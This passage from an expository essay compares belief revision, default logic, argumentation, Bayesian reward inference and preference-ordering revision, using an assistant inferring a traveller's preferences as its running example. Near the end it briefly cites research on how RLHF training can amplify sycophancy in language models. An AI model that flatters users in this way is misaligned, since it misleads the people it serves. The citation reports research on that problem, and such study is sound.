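$S$ is the union of all the stages. The definition is circular because the consistency test at each stage uses the finished set $S$, so finding $S$ means guessing it and then checking that the stages produce it. Suppose the guess is everything that follows from $b$, $t$, $e$ and $o$. Stage 0 contains $b$. The first default adds $t$ at stage 1, the next adds $e$ at stage 2, and the last adds $o$ at stage 3. Every default passes the consistency test, so the guess was right.

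Now Alice says that she doesn't care about emissions, so $\neg e$ is added to the facts. The assistant still derives $t$ from the bookings. The default from $t$ to $e$ fails the consistency test, so the default from $e$ to $o$ lacks its prerequisite. The assistant keeps booking trains and stops buying offsets. It reaches this result without choosing among remainders, because a default works in only one direction. In a belief base, the conditional $t \to e$ also lets the assistant infer $\neg t$ from $\neg e$, which is how one remainder led to the conclusion that Alice does not prefer trains.

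### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating such an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. If Alice says "I prefer planes", this rebuts the assistant's inference, and the assistant should now believe $\neg t$. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion. If Alice says "I had an ear infection and couldn't fly", this undercuts the inference but leaves her preference open.

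Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, illustrate undercutting with an object that looks red under a red lamp. The lamp is no reason to think the object isn't red, since red things look red in red light too. Similarly, Alice's ear infection is no reason to think she doesn't prefer trains, since someone who loves trains would also take the train with an ear infection. Pollock's test is whether the evidence would have been absent if the conclusion were false. Once the assistant knows about the infection, it can't assume that Alice would have flown if she had preferred planes, so it can no longer infer from her train trip that she prefers trains.

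Reiter's rule, as written above, mishandles the infection. The infection is consistent with a preference for trains, so the default passes its test and the assistant goes on believing $t$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists this as a failure of default logic in general. That is too harsh, because Reiter's format allows a justification that differs from the conclusion. The builders can borrow a device from another formalism, John McCarthy's circumscription, and add the condition that nothing abnormal ($ab$) was going on:

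$$\frac{b \;:\; t \wedge \neg ab}{t}$$

The builders add "if she couldn't fly, the case was abnormal" to the facts. When Alice mentions her ear, $ab$ follows and the default no longer applies. If a strike or a company ban on flying turns up later, they can add it in the same way without rewriting the default. John Horty instead gives defaults weights and lets the assistant reason about those weights using further defaults. An undercutter then lowers a default's weight until the default can no longer apply.

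Neither device covers the case where the infection affected only one of the three trips. The other two bookings are still some evidence of the preference, but a default either applies or doesn't, whereas a probabilistic system can lower its confidence by degrees.

### When defaults conflict

Suppose Alice also rates every trip, giving her flights five stars and her trains three. The assistant has another default for ratings, which is to conclude that someone does not prefer $x$ if she consistently rates $y$ above $x$. The bookings and the ratings now support opposite conclusions, so there are two extensions. In one, Alice prefers trains, wants to cut her emissions and wants offsets. In the other, she does not prefer trains, and the assistant has no view on emissions or offsets.

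A cautious (or "skeptical") reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, which here is little more than the bookings and ratings. A bold (or "credulous") reasoner picks one extension and believes all of it. Some logicians instead define bold conclusions as everything that appears in at least one extension. These include both that Alice prefers trains and that she doesn't, so they are useful only as a list of possibilities, which an assistant could use to decide what to ask her.

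The right degree of caution depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Horty makes this point about conclusions that each extension supports for a different reason. For example, Alice probably wants the assistant to book early whether she prefers trains or planes, because rail fares rise in one case and air fares rise in the other. Horty would accept such a conclusion when acting on it brings a large benefit relative to the harm of being wrong, and avoid it when errors would do serious harm. By this standard, the assistant can book early, but it shouldn't buy offsets when only one of the two extensions supports doing so.

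Priorities among defaults can remove the conflict. If the builders rank evidence from bookings above evidence from ratings, only the extension with trains remains. Logicians have proposed ranking defaults by how reliable their source is, how recent they are, or how specific they are. Under a ranking by specificity, a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds.

When someone is an exception to one default, an assistant has to decide which other defaults still apply to them. Suppose business travellers usually prefer planes and want airport lounge access and itemised receipts, but Alice, a business traveller, prefers trains. In some systems, this one exception stops the assistant from applying any default about business travellers to her, which logicians call the drowning problem. In others, the assistant would still assume that she wants lounge access. Robert Koons suggests asking which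 properties are causally connected. Lounge access is connected with flying, so the assistant should drop that assumption, but it has no reason to stop assuming that she wants receipts.

### Keeping the reasons

Truth maintenance systems, developed in the 1970s, record the reasons for each belief. An assistant that did the same could update its conclusions when Alice speaks without recomputing all of them. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) describes algorithms that use the recorded reasons to update beliefs when a hypothesis fails and to find the assumptions behind any belief.

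In Doyle's later version, a justification names the beliefs that must be present, the beliefs that must be absent, and the conclusion. For Alice's trains it could be:

$$\langle\, b \mid i \;\to\; t \,\rangle$$

The program accepts $t$ as long as it accepts the bookings $b$ and does not accept the ear infection $i$. When Alice mentions her ear infection, $t$ loses its justification. So does $e$, which depended on $t$, and so does $o$, which depended on $e$. Her liking for window seats has a separate justification and stays. If the assistant had a second reason to believe that she wants offsets, such as an explicit request, $o$ would stay too.

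Beliefs can also return. If Alice realises that the infection was a year earlier, the program withdraws $i$ and accepts $t$, $e$ and $o$ again. They return because their original evidence counts again, which was not true of the returning preferences that were a problem for the Recovery postulate.

Values create a special difficulty for this method because, as de Font-Reaulx pointed out, an observer can infer an aim from an action and an action from an aim. If the assistant records Alice's concern about emissions as a reason to think she prefers trains, and her preference for trains as a reason to think she is concerned about emissions, the two beliefs could keep supporting each other after the bookings have stopped counting as evidence. To avoid such circular support, Doyle's algorithms require each belief to be well founded, meaning that it must trace back to grounds that do not depend on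 it.

### Arguments that attack one another

A truth maintenance system handles an undercutter that its builders have listed, but Alice's explanation may itself be open to question. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed representing such disputes as a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. Structured argumentation systems, such as Henry Prakken's ASPIC+, also represent the parts of each argument. An attack may contradict the conclusion, undercut the inference or contradict a premise. "Those tickets were for my sister" would attack a premise.

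Consider three arguments:

- A: Alice took the train three times although flights were cheaper, so she prefers trains.
- B: She had an ear infection and couldn't fly, so the bookings do not show what she prefers.
- C: Her calendar shows flights in the same weeks, so she could fly.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. The most cautious way to evaluate them starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, in this case C. The assistant accepts C and therefore rejects B. Since B was the only argument attacking A, the assistant accepts A again. *TRACE* (2026), which applies this method to auditing AI agents, calls this last step reinstatement. The logic is sound, but the assistant has used a calendar to overrule what Alice said about her own ear.

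Preferences among arguments can prevent this, because an attack then fails if the attacker ranks below its target. If the builders rank Alice's word above inferences from her calendar, C does not defeat B and the assistant no longer concludes that she prefers trains. Another option is to rank arguments by their weakest step, as Pollock and Gillies do. Suppose the step from bookings to trains has strength 0.8, the step to emissions 0.4 and the step to offsets 0.6. The argument for offsets then has strength 0.4, and a contrary argument at least that strong defeats it. Independent reasons do not add up, however. If Alice's diet and her heating each gave an independent reason of strength 0.4 to think that she cares about emissions, the conclusion would still have strength 0.4, whereas under a probabilistic method each reason would normally make it more likely.

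Pollock and Gillies also show why an agent should remember arguments it doesn't accept. Suppose two of Alice's colleagues, equally trustworthy, each tell the assistant that the other is a liar. It should believe neither accusation. If one of them then says that Alice wants aisle seats, the assistant should not believe that either, because the other colleague's unresolved accusation still counts against the speaker. If the assistant stored only the statements it accepts, it would have no record of that accusation.

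### Default inference as revision

The two traditions have a close formal connection, which Makinson and Gärdenfors worked out. Write $p \mathrel{|\!\sim} q$ for "$q$ follows by default from $p$". Given a belief set $K$,

$$p \mathrel{|\!\sim} q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad q \in K * p$$

To find out what follows by default from $p$, the agent revises its beliefs by $p$ and looks at the result. The background beliefs do the work of the defaults, so each belief set produces its own relation of default consequence. Postulates for revision become principles of default inference:

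| Revision postulate | Principle of default inference |
|---|---|
| Success | $p \mathrel{|\!\sim} p$ |
| Superexpansion | If $p \wedge q \mathrel{|\!\sim} r$, then $p \mathrel{|\!\sim} (q \to r)$ |
| Subexpansion | If $p \mathrel{|\!\sim} r$, and $\neg q$ does not follow by default from $p$, then $p \wedge q \mathrel{|\!\sim} r$ |

Nebel proved in *Belief Revision and Default Reasoning* (1991) that revising a finite belief base of ranked statements by some facts gives exactly the same result as treating the statements as ranked defaults, adding the facts and drawing the cautious conclusions. If $t$ is in the top rank, $t \to e$ and $e \to o$ are below it, and $\neg e$ is added, the only extension keeps $t$ and $e \to o$, as the better remainder did. But the defaults in this theorem are ordinary statements, so $t \to e$ also allows the inference from $\neg e$ to $\neg t$. If all three statements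 have the same rank, there is a second extension in which Alice does not prefer trains. Reiter's one-way defaults produce no such extension.

The larger difference concerns undercutting. Alice's infection is consistent with everything the assistant believes, so Vacuity requires it to add the infection to its beliefs without giving any up, and it goes on buying offsets. Pollock and Gillies argue that AGM theory goes wrong here because consistency rules out only rebutting defeaters. Contraction would give the right result, but someone first has to recognise that the remark calls for it, and the postulates provide no way to do that.

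A defender of AGM theory can reply that the assistant must also have believed that nothing prevented Alice from flying. Her remark contradicts this belief, so Vacuity doesn't apply, and a suitable ranking will remove the belief about trains too. The reply works, but it requires the assistant to hold beliefs that exclude every possible undercutter, or one general belief that nothing abnormal was happening. The builders then have to supply much the same information as they would for a default with exceptions.

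Pollock and Gillies go further and reject the idea that revision is a function of a belief set and a new statement. What an agent should believe depends on the arguments for its old beliefs and for the new statement, and a belief set contains neither. Wolfgang Spohn has objected that Pollock's theory has no standard except intuitions about particular cases. This is a weakness when intuitions differ, but they don't differ in the ear infection case.

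| Feature | AGM revision | Default and argument systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rules such as "if $p$, normally $q$" | Not among the statements the agent accepts | Stated explicitly |
| Undercutting | Only if the agent already believed that no undercutter was present | Direct in argumentation; default logic needs exceptions or weights |
| Number of results | One, once a selection function or ranking is fixed | Reiter's logic can give none, one or several extensions |
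| Reasoning by cases | Available under Superexpansion | Missing from Reiter's logic |
| Withdrawing a belief without accepting its opposite | Contraction | Possible by blocking a default or adding a constraint |

Reasoning by cases matters when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the assistant has two default rules. One lets it infer that Alice avoids flying if she repeatedly takes the train, and the other lets it infer the same if she repeatedly takes the coach. A damaged record shows that she repeatedly took one or the other, but not which. Reiter's default logic does not let the assistant conclude that she avoids flying, because it can't establish the prerequisite of either rule.

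The constraints in the last row come from David Poole's version of default reasoning. A constraint is a statement that the agent's chosen defaults must not contradict, although the agent doesn't believe it. The constraint $\neg t$ stops the assistant from concluding that Alice prefers trains, without making it conclude that she doesn't. Nebel shows that using a constraint this way works like contraction on a belief base.

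### Arguing with an assistant about what one wants

In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) propose that people and AI systems use argumentation to work out preferences together. In their example, an assistant offers a beach holiday in Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when asked why, cites an Amnesty International report on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant plans the Miami trip and, ideally, takes the user's ethical concern into account in later decisions.

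Formally, the arguments for the two holidays attack each other, and the argument about labour practices defeats the one for Dubai. The dialogue relies on argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument. One has the form "in these circumstances, this action will achieve a goal and so promote a value". It has sixteen critical questions, including whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action harms some other value. Either party can use them to find an argument's weak points.

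People may also withdraw or refine a preference. In another example, a user who appeals to a universal right to life also supports the death penalty. The system points out the contradiction, and the user limits the right to people who have not killed. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the system to explore a person's reasons without trying to persuade them. They acknowledge that there is still no formal account of how beliefs change in response to such a challenge. Belief revision is an obvious candidate to supply one.

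Their rule about incomplete arguments would need an exception for corrections. Under the rule, a claim does not defeat an opposing argument until the speaker gives a reason for it. If the assistant applied that rule to "I don't care about emissions", it could keep buying offsets until Alice explained herself. Her statement should be enough to stop the purchases, even if she has no reasons to give.

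The proposal is a research plan with no trial of the full dialogue, and no later trial is known. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues report only preliminary work, in which language models could classify arguments by scheme but had trouble telling similar schemes apart. A related project in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) uses argument schemes to evaluate the reasoning of language models and has produced an annotated collection of ethical arguments. It does not test whether an assistant gets a person's preferences right more often after arguing with them.

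### Who writes the defaults?

Someone must supply the defaults, exceptions and priorities in all these systems, just as someone must supply a ranking in AGM theory. Horty's defaults about priorities let the assistant reason about which rule should take precedence, but someone must write those too. Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand, gives an idea of the effort. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes four decades of work and more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs.

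Tudor and colleagues favour learning the rules from data. Their FOLD algorithms look for a general rule and then for its exceptions. Given one bird that flies and a penguin that doesn't, they learn that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and that penguins are abnormal. This method is harder to apply to preferences, which can't be observed as easily as flight. To learn when repeated bookings fail to show a preference, the algorithm would need examples of travellers whose real preferences were already known. In practice, these examples would have to come from the travellers' own reports and would include any mistakes in them.

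Priorities could also come from how people organise concepts. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Expectations Orderings, and Conceptual Spaces*, Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors treat default inference as classical logic plus an ordering of expectations, and explain those expectations with a geometrical model of concepts. This could explain why an assistant expects a typical business traveller to want a flight, but it would not by itself show how far Alice differs from the typical case.

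Language models reduce the need to list exceptions in advance. Tudor and colleagues describe chatbots in which a language model translates ordinary speech into logical statements and a separate program reasons with them. A model in that role could recognise that an ear infection explains three train journeys, even if no builder had thought of ear infections, and the program would then withdraw the right conclusions. But if the model misread the remark about the infection as a statement that Alice dislikes trains, the program would draw the wrong conclusion.

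## Bayesian updating over reward functions

The builders of a Bayesian system don't need to list the exceptions to each default, but they have to specify how likely each of Alice's choices is under each candidate reward function. Most of the method's failures come from getting these likelihoods wrong.

### The reward posterior

Let $R$ be a candidate reward function and $D$ the evidence so far. Bayes' theorem gives the reward posterior:

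$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(R)$ is the prior, the probability of $R$ before the evidence, and $P(D \mid R)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if $R$ is the person's reward function. Under conditionalisation, the posterior becomes the system's new probability for $R$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the rule as a procedure in which the agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the other probabilities by a common factor until they sum to one, which preserves their ratios.

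Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to reward functions in 2007, because behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. They assumed that people choose better options more often:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

$Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the total reward, under reward function $R$, that someone in situation $s$ can expect from action $a$ if they act as well as possible afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option, from random choice at $\beta = 0$ towards perfect choice as $\beta$ grows. Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the person is not exploring and chooses the same way over time, so the likelihoods of separate choices multiply. They proved that a system loses the least reward on average by acting on the posterior mean, which is the average of the reward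 functions weighted by their probabilities.

Researchers still use this choice rule, usually called Boltzmann rationality. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to decide which demonstration to request next. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) combines it with a prior that lets different demonstrations come from people with different reward functions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the posterior, because it can be calculated exactly only in a few special cases. Many methods for training language models on human comparisons use a two-option version called the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards.

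### Alice's trips in numbers

Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 that Alice wants to cut her emissions. It thinks she takes a train with probability 0.9 if she does and 0.3 if she doesn't. With $\beta = 1$, this means that the train is worth about 2.2 points more to her than the flight in the first case and about 0.8 points less in the second. After three train trips, the probability is

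$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^3}{0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3} = \frac{27}{28} \approx 0.96$$

Then Alice says "I don't care about emissions." Suppose the assistant expects this remark from 5% of people who want to cut their emissions and 60% of people who don't. The remark is 12 times as likely if Alice doesn't want to cut hers, so the odds that she does fall from 27 to 1, based on her trips, to 27 to 12. That still leaves a probability of about 0.69 that she wants to cut her emissions.

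The assistant may then keep buying offsets. Suppose they are worth 4 points to Alice if she wants to cut her emissions and nothing if she doesn't, and their price is equivalent to 2 points either way. If the probability that she wants to cut her emissions is 0.69, the offsets have an expected value of about 2.8 points, which is more than their price. An assistant that acts on the posterior mean therefore buys them, even though Alice has just said she doesn't care.

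The builders could avoid this by using a different likelihood. If they thought that only 1 in 500 people who want to cut their emissions would make such a remark, the probability would fall to about 0.08 and the purchases would stop. Conditionalisation determines how to combine the likelihoods, but the builders have to supply them, much as they have to supply an entrenchment ranking in AGM theory.

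### Adding the ear infection

Now suppose the model includes the possibility that an ear infection kept Alice from flying. The infection is independent of her values, and if she had it, she would have taken the train whether or not she cares about emissions. Once she mentions it, the three trips are equally likely in both cases, so they provide no evidence about whether she cares.

| What the assistant knows | Odds that she wants to cut emissions | Probability |
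|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Three train trips | 27 to 1 | 0.96 |
| The trips, and "I don't care about emissions" | 27 to 12 | 0.69 |
| The trips and the infection | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| The trips, the infection and "I don't care about emissions" | 1 to 12 | 0.08 |

Bayesian updating can handle an undercutting defeater if the model contains the undercutting fact. If the infection affected only one of the trips, the other two would still count as evidence, and the odds would be 9 to 1 before her remark about emissions and 9 to 12 after it. If the model treats her preference for window seats as independent of this evidence, the probability of that preference doesn't change.

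Statisticians call this explaining away. When either of two causes could account for an observation, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. The assistant can begin to suspect the infection before Alice mentions it. Suppose it gives a prior of 1% to an infection covering all three trips. The trips raise this to about 2.6%, and her remark about emissions raises it to about 11%, because the infection would reconcile what she says with what she did. For the same reason, the probability that she wants to cut her emissions is now about 0.62, compared with 0.69 in the model without an infection.

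If an assistant's model doesn't include the infection, hearing about it leaves the assistant's probability at 0.96. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that two agents with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The paper uses Bayesian updating as the standard for judging how a language model changes its beliefs, and notes that applying this standard requires first knowing the model's background beliefs.

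The builders could include a broad variable for "something kept her from flying" without having to think of ear infections in particular. This variable would serve the same purpose as the abnormality condition in a default. The assistant would still have to recognise that a remark about an ear is relevant to that variable.

### Probabilities of zero and one

Conditionalisation cannot change a probability of zero or one. If $P(R) = 0$, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is zero whatever the evidence, so the posterior is zero too. If the agent gives a hypothesis probability one, it gives the alternatives zero, and they stay at zero, so its confidence in the hypothesis never falls. For example, an assistant that starts out certain that Alice wants to cut her emissions stays certain however often she denies it.

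In AGM terms, Bayesian updating can expand an agent's certainties but cannot revise them. Let $K$ be the set of statements that an agent gives probability one. After it conditionalises on $p$, the agent is certain of $q$ exactly when it was already certain that $p$ implies $q$. Its new certainties are therefore $K + p$, the result of an AGM expansion. If $p$ contradicts $K$, then $P(p) = 0$, and the agent cannot conditionalise on $p$ because the formula would divide by zero. AGM revision was designed for this case, in which an agent accepts a statement it had firmly rejected.

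Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, is the usual advice to reserve probabilities zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. It protects Alice from overconfident builders. But conditionalisation itself breaks the rule, because it assigns the evidence probability one. If the assistant conditionalises on "Alice took the train three times" and the tickets turn out to be her sister's, it cannot lower the probability of those trips by conditionalising again.

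Richard Jeffrey's rule avoids this by allowing uncertain evidence. Let $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ be mutually exclusive possibilities that cover every case, and suppose experience changes their probabilities to $q_1, q_2, \ldots$. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(X) = \sum_i q_i\, P_{\text{old}}(X \mid E_i)$$

Suppose Alice speaks over a bad line, and the assistant is 80% sure she said she doesn't care about emissions. If she said it, the probability that she wants to cut them is 0.69, and if she didn't, it is about 0.98. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a probability of 0.75. The assistant can later revise its view of what she said, because it never became certain.

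Jeffrey's rule cannot raise a prior of zero, since every term in the sum is then zero. It also has trouble with undercutting. Suppose that before the call, the assistant considers a fault on the line irrelevant to what Alice will say. Jeffrey's rule keeps all probabilities conditional on each $E_i$ fixed, so a fault remains irrelevant after the call. If the assistant then learns that the line was garbling words, it stays just as sure of what Alice said.

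Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that neither conditionalisation nor Jeffrey's rule can handle evidence that undercuts beliefs formed directly from experience. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, accepts this and proposes a new rule for evidence whose meaning depends on background theory. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, denies that there is a problem. In practice, an assistant can often avoid the problem by conditionalising on "the microphone registered these words" and modelling possible faults. It must then be certain of its own logs, which can be wrong, but this is safer than being certain of what Alice said.

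### Hypotheses nobody listed

Cromwell's rule can't help with a hypothesis no one has thought of. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food inspector who orders five dishes to find out whether a restaurant follows hygiene rules. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests come back positive. This result has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 in a careless kitchen and 1 in 10 billion in a careful one, so conditionalisation makes her almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, a possibility her two hypotheses left out.

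Wenmackers and Romeijn give her a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", with no definite probability. When she realises the strips may be contaminated, she separates that hypothesis from the catch-all and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. The five positive tests can then count in favour of contamination, even though she had the results before she thought of it. The same procedure would let the assistant add an ear infection to its model after Alice mentions one.

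A standard Bayesian agent eventually settles on the true hypothesis if it is on the agent's list, but the added flexibility removes this guarantee. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that an agent following this proposal may never settle on the true hypothesis, because someone can keep inventing false ones that fit the past evidence perfectly. The paper's revised version of the proposal recovers a form of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for old evidence, but the inspector suspected the strips entirely because of old evidence.

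An assistant could treat very surprising evidence as a sign that a hypothesis is missing. This works for the inspector, whose results were improbable under both of her hypotheses, but it fails for Alice. Under the model without an infection, three train trips had a probability of about 0.38, and her remark about emissions then had a probability of about 0.07. Neither is low enough to count as very surprising. A wrong explanation that fits the evidence well produces no surprise. The assistant also needs a sensible baseline for judging surprise, because any long and detailed history is improbable under every hypothesis.

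Another approach is to allow any hypothesis that language can express. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), each hypothesis is an English description paired with a Python program, and simpler descriptions have higher priors. A language model proposes a small pool of hypotheses, and the program weighs them against the data. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) also calculates explicit weights for hypotheses written as free text. *BED-LLM* (2025) applies a related method to people's film preferences. It aims for at least 15 hypotheses about a user, discards those that don't fit the answers so far, and chooses a multiple-choice question to ask next.

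This is the best of the replies, because "she had an ear infection" can have a positive prior before anyone thinks of it. The remaining problem is search. A hypothesis that the language model never proposes doesn't affect what the assistant does, much as if its prior were zero. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, acknowledge this in their version of Twenty Questions, where the model keeps a short list of animals and adds to it after each answer. They call these additions a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating. They also found that language models update badly when they answer without reasoning first, but that current models that reason come very close to the exact posterior in a simple protein-classification task.

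### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Misspecification also occurs when the true reward function is on the list but the assumed link between values and behaviour is wrong. More data can then make the AI more confident in the wrong reward function. Suppose Alice doesn't care about emissions and takes the train because of a permanent ear condition, a possibility her assistant's model doesn't include. After ten train trips, the assistant is 99.998% sure that she wants to cut her emissions. When she denies it, its confidence falls only to 99.98%.

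*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies errors of this kind, in which a robot is wrong about what options a person had. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward function, of the options the robot thinks they had, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want. Alice's assistant would make this mistake if she loves flying but was too ill to fly. Some mistakes about options are less harmful than others, so builders may be able to err on the safer side.

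*Human irrationality* (2021) compared reward inference using the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted simulated person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further off. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

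The theoretical results appear to conflict. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that an adversary could construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

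*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann model tolerates several kinds of error, but not even a small error in the discount factor (how much less a person values later rewards) or in the assumptions about what each action leads to. With either of these errors, nobody can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance between two reward functions and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated.

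Behaviour leaves some features of a reward function hidden. Suppose Alice's reward function gives her a bonus when she reaches a station and subtracts it, adjusted for the delay, when she leaves. The two amounts cancel, so she makes the same trips as she would without them. If the assistant gets the adjustment for delay slightly wrong, the amounts no longer cancel in its calculations, and because the bonus can be any size, the difference can outweigh everything else she cares about. This is a worst case, and a prior that makes such bonuses unlikely would reduce the danger, but the accuracy of the inference would then depend on the prior rather than on Alice's behaviour.

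*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. When people are slightly mistaken about their objective, or choose more or less randomly than the system assumes, the learned reward function still carries over to new settings as well as their own behaviour does, apart from ordinary estimation error. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results, which concern different mistakes. Choosing more or less randomly than assumed, for example, only rescales the inferred reward.

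Rescaling is harmless when choices are the only evidence, but Alice has also made a remark about emissions. If the builders set $\beta$ at 2 when the right value is 1, the three trips favour caring by about 258 to 1 instead of 27 to 1. Her remark then lowers the probability that she cares to 0.96, when it should lower it to 0.69. If they set $\beta$ at 0.5, the same remark lowers the probability to 0.36. An assistant that overrates how deliberately people choose will therefore give too little weight to what they say.

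Similar problems affect the comparisons that developers use to train language models. The Bradley–Terry model implies that preferences never run in a circle, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people do prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide each comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the basic model also assumes everyone giving feedback has the same preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which people's choices favour one pair of answers over another on average, but the best-fitting reward function gives that pair the lower average reward. More comparisons wouldn't fix this, because that function is the best fit even with unlimited data.

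Some researchers try to learn the link between values and behaviour instead of assuming it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is already known. If Alice's assistant were trained this way, it would face the same shortage of examples as an algorithm that learns defaults. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that people always choose in the same way, and models someone who is still finding out what they like.

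Other methods have the system ask the person for more information. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot identifies features that the demonstrations neglected and asks for new demonstrations that focus on those features. It treats the new demonstrations as reliable about those features and unreliable about the rest. An assistant could similarly ask Alice to choose a trip with emissions in mind, and then infer little from her choice of seat. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also corrects the posterior itself where the evidence left a feature's importance unclear, before asking the person to compare options. This method needs a list of candidate features, which a language model can supply. With such a list, an assistant could notice that Alice's bookings don't show whether she cares about low emissions or a good view, but it would ask about her health only if health were on the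 list.

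## Changing one comparison in a preference ordering

To book a trip, Alice's assistant needs to rank all the ways she could travel. Suppose it puts trains first, then coaches, planes and cars. Then she says, "I'd rather fly than take the train." If the assistant reverses only that comparison, it has trains above coaches, coaches above planes, and planes above trains. This is a cycle, so whichever of the three it books, it ranks another one higher. To avoid cycles, an ordering has to be transitive, meaning that if $x$ ranks above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, then $x$ ranks above $z$. The assistant must therefore also change how it ranks coaches against trains or planes, although Alice did not mention coaches.

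In 1995 Sven Ove Hansson adapted AGM theory to this problem and distinguished four kinds of preference change. Revision and contraction carry over from beliefs. In revision a person acquires a preference, as Alice does for planes over trains, and in contraction a person loses one. Addition and subtraction change the list of options. Addition puts a new option on the list, such as a night bus, and subtraction removes one, as when a railway line closes.

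Transitivity also complicates contraction. When Alice mentions her ear infection, the assistant should stop ranking trains above planes. If it deletes only that comparison, the ranking still follows by transitivity, because trains are above coaches and coaches are above planes, so it must delete one of those comparisons as well. *Efficient minimal preference change* gives an algorithm that withdraws a single preference in time proportional to the size of the problem, but proves that withdrawing a whole set of preferences with as little loss as possible is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

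### Building a new ordering step by step

Haret and Wallner proposed a revision procedure that works like entrenchment, except that it ranks comparisons between options. For example, suppose the old ordering is 1 (train), 2 (coach), 3 (plane), 4 (car). Its direct comparisons are those between neighbours: 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 4. The new information is 3 over 1. The assistant is surer of 1 over 2 than of the other two direct comparisons, which it ranks equally.

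1. It accepts 3 over 1, along with every old comparison that is not part of a cycle with it. Cars are still below everything else.
2. It tries its best remaining comparison, 1 over 2. This creates no cycle, so it stays, and 3 over 2 now follows by transitivity.
3. It tries 2 over 3. This would create a cycle, so the assistant leaves it out.

The resulting order is plane, train, coach, car (3, 1, 2, 4). If the assistant had been surer of coaches over planes (2 over 3) than of trains over coaches (1 over 2), it would have put coaches first and reached 2, 3, 1, 4. If it had been equally sure of both comparisons, it would have tried to add them together, failed, and dropped both. It would then have no view on how coaches compare with trains or planes.

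Four postulates describe the procedure. In them, $\pi$ stands for the old ordering and $o$ for the new preferences, or $o_1$ and $o_2$ if they come in two parts.

- $P_1$: the result contains $o$, some direct comparisons from $\pi$, and what follows from these by transitivity. It has no cycles.
- $P_2$: the result keeps every comparison that is not involved in a cycle with $o$.
- $P_3$: revising by both parts at once yields no comparison that would be missing if the assistant revised by $o_1$ and then simply added $o_2$ and its consequences.
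- $P_4$: if adding $o_2$ in this way creates no cycle, revising by both parts at once also yields every comparison that the two steps yield.

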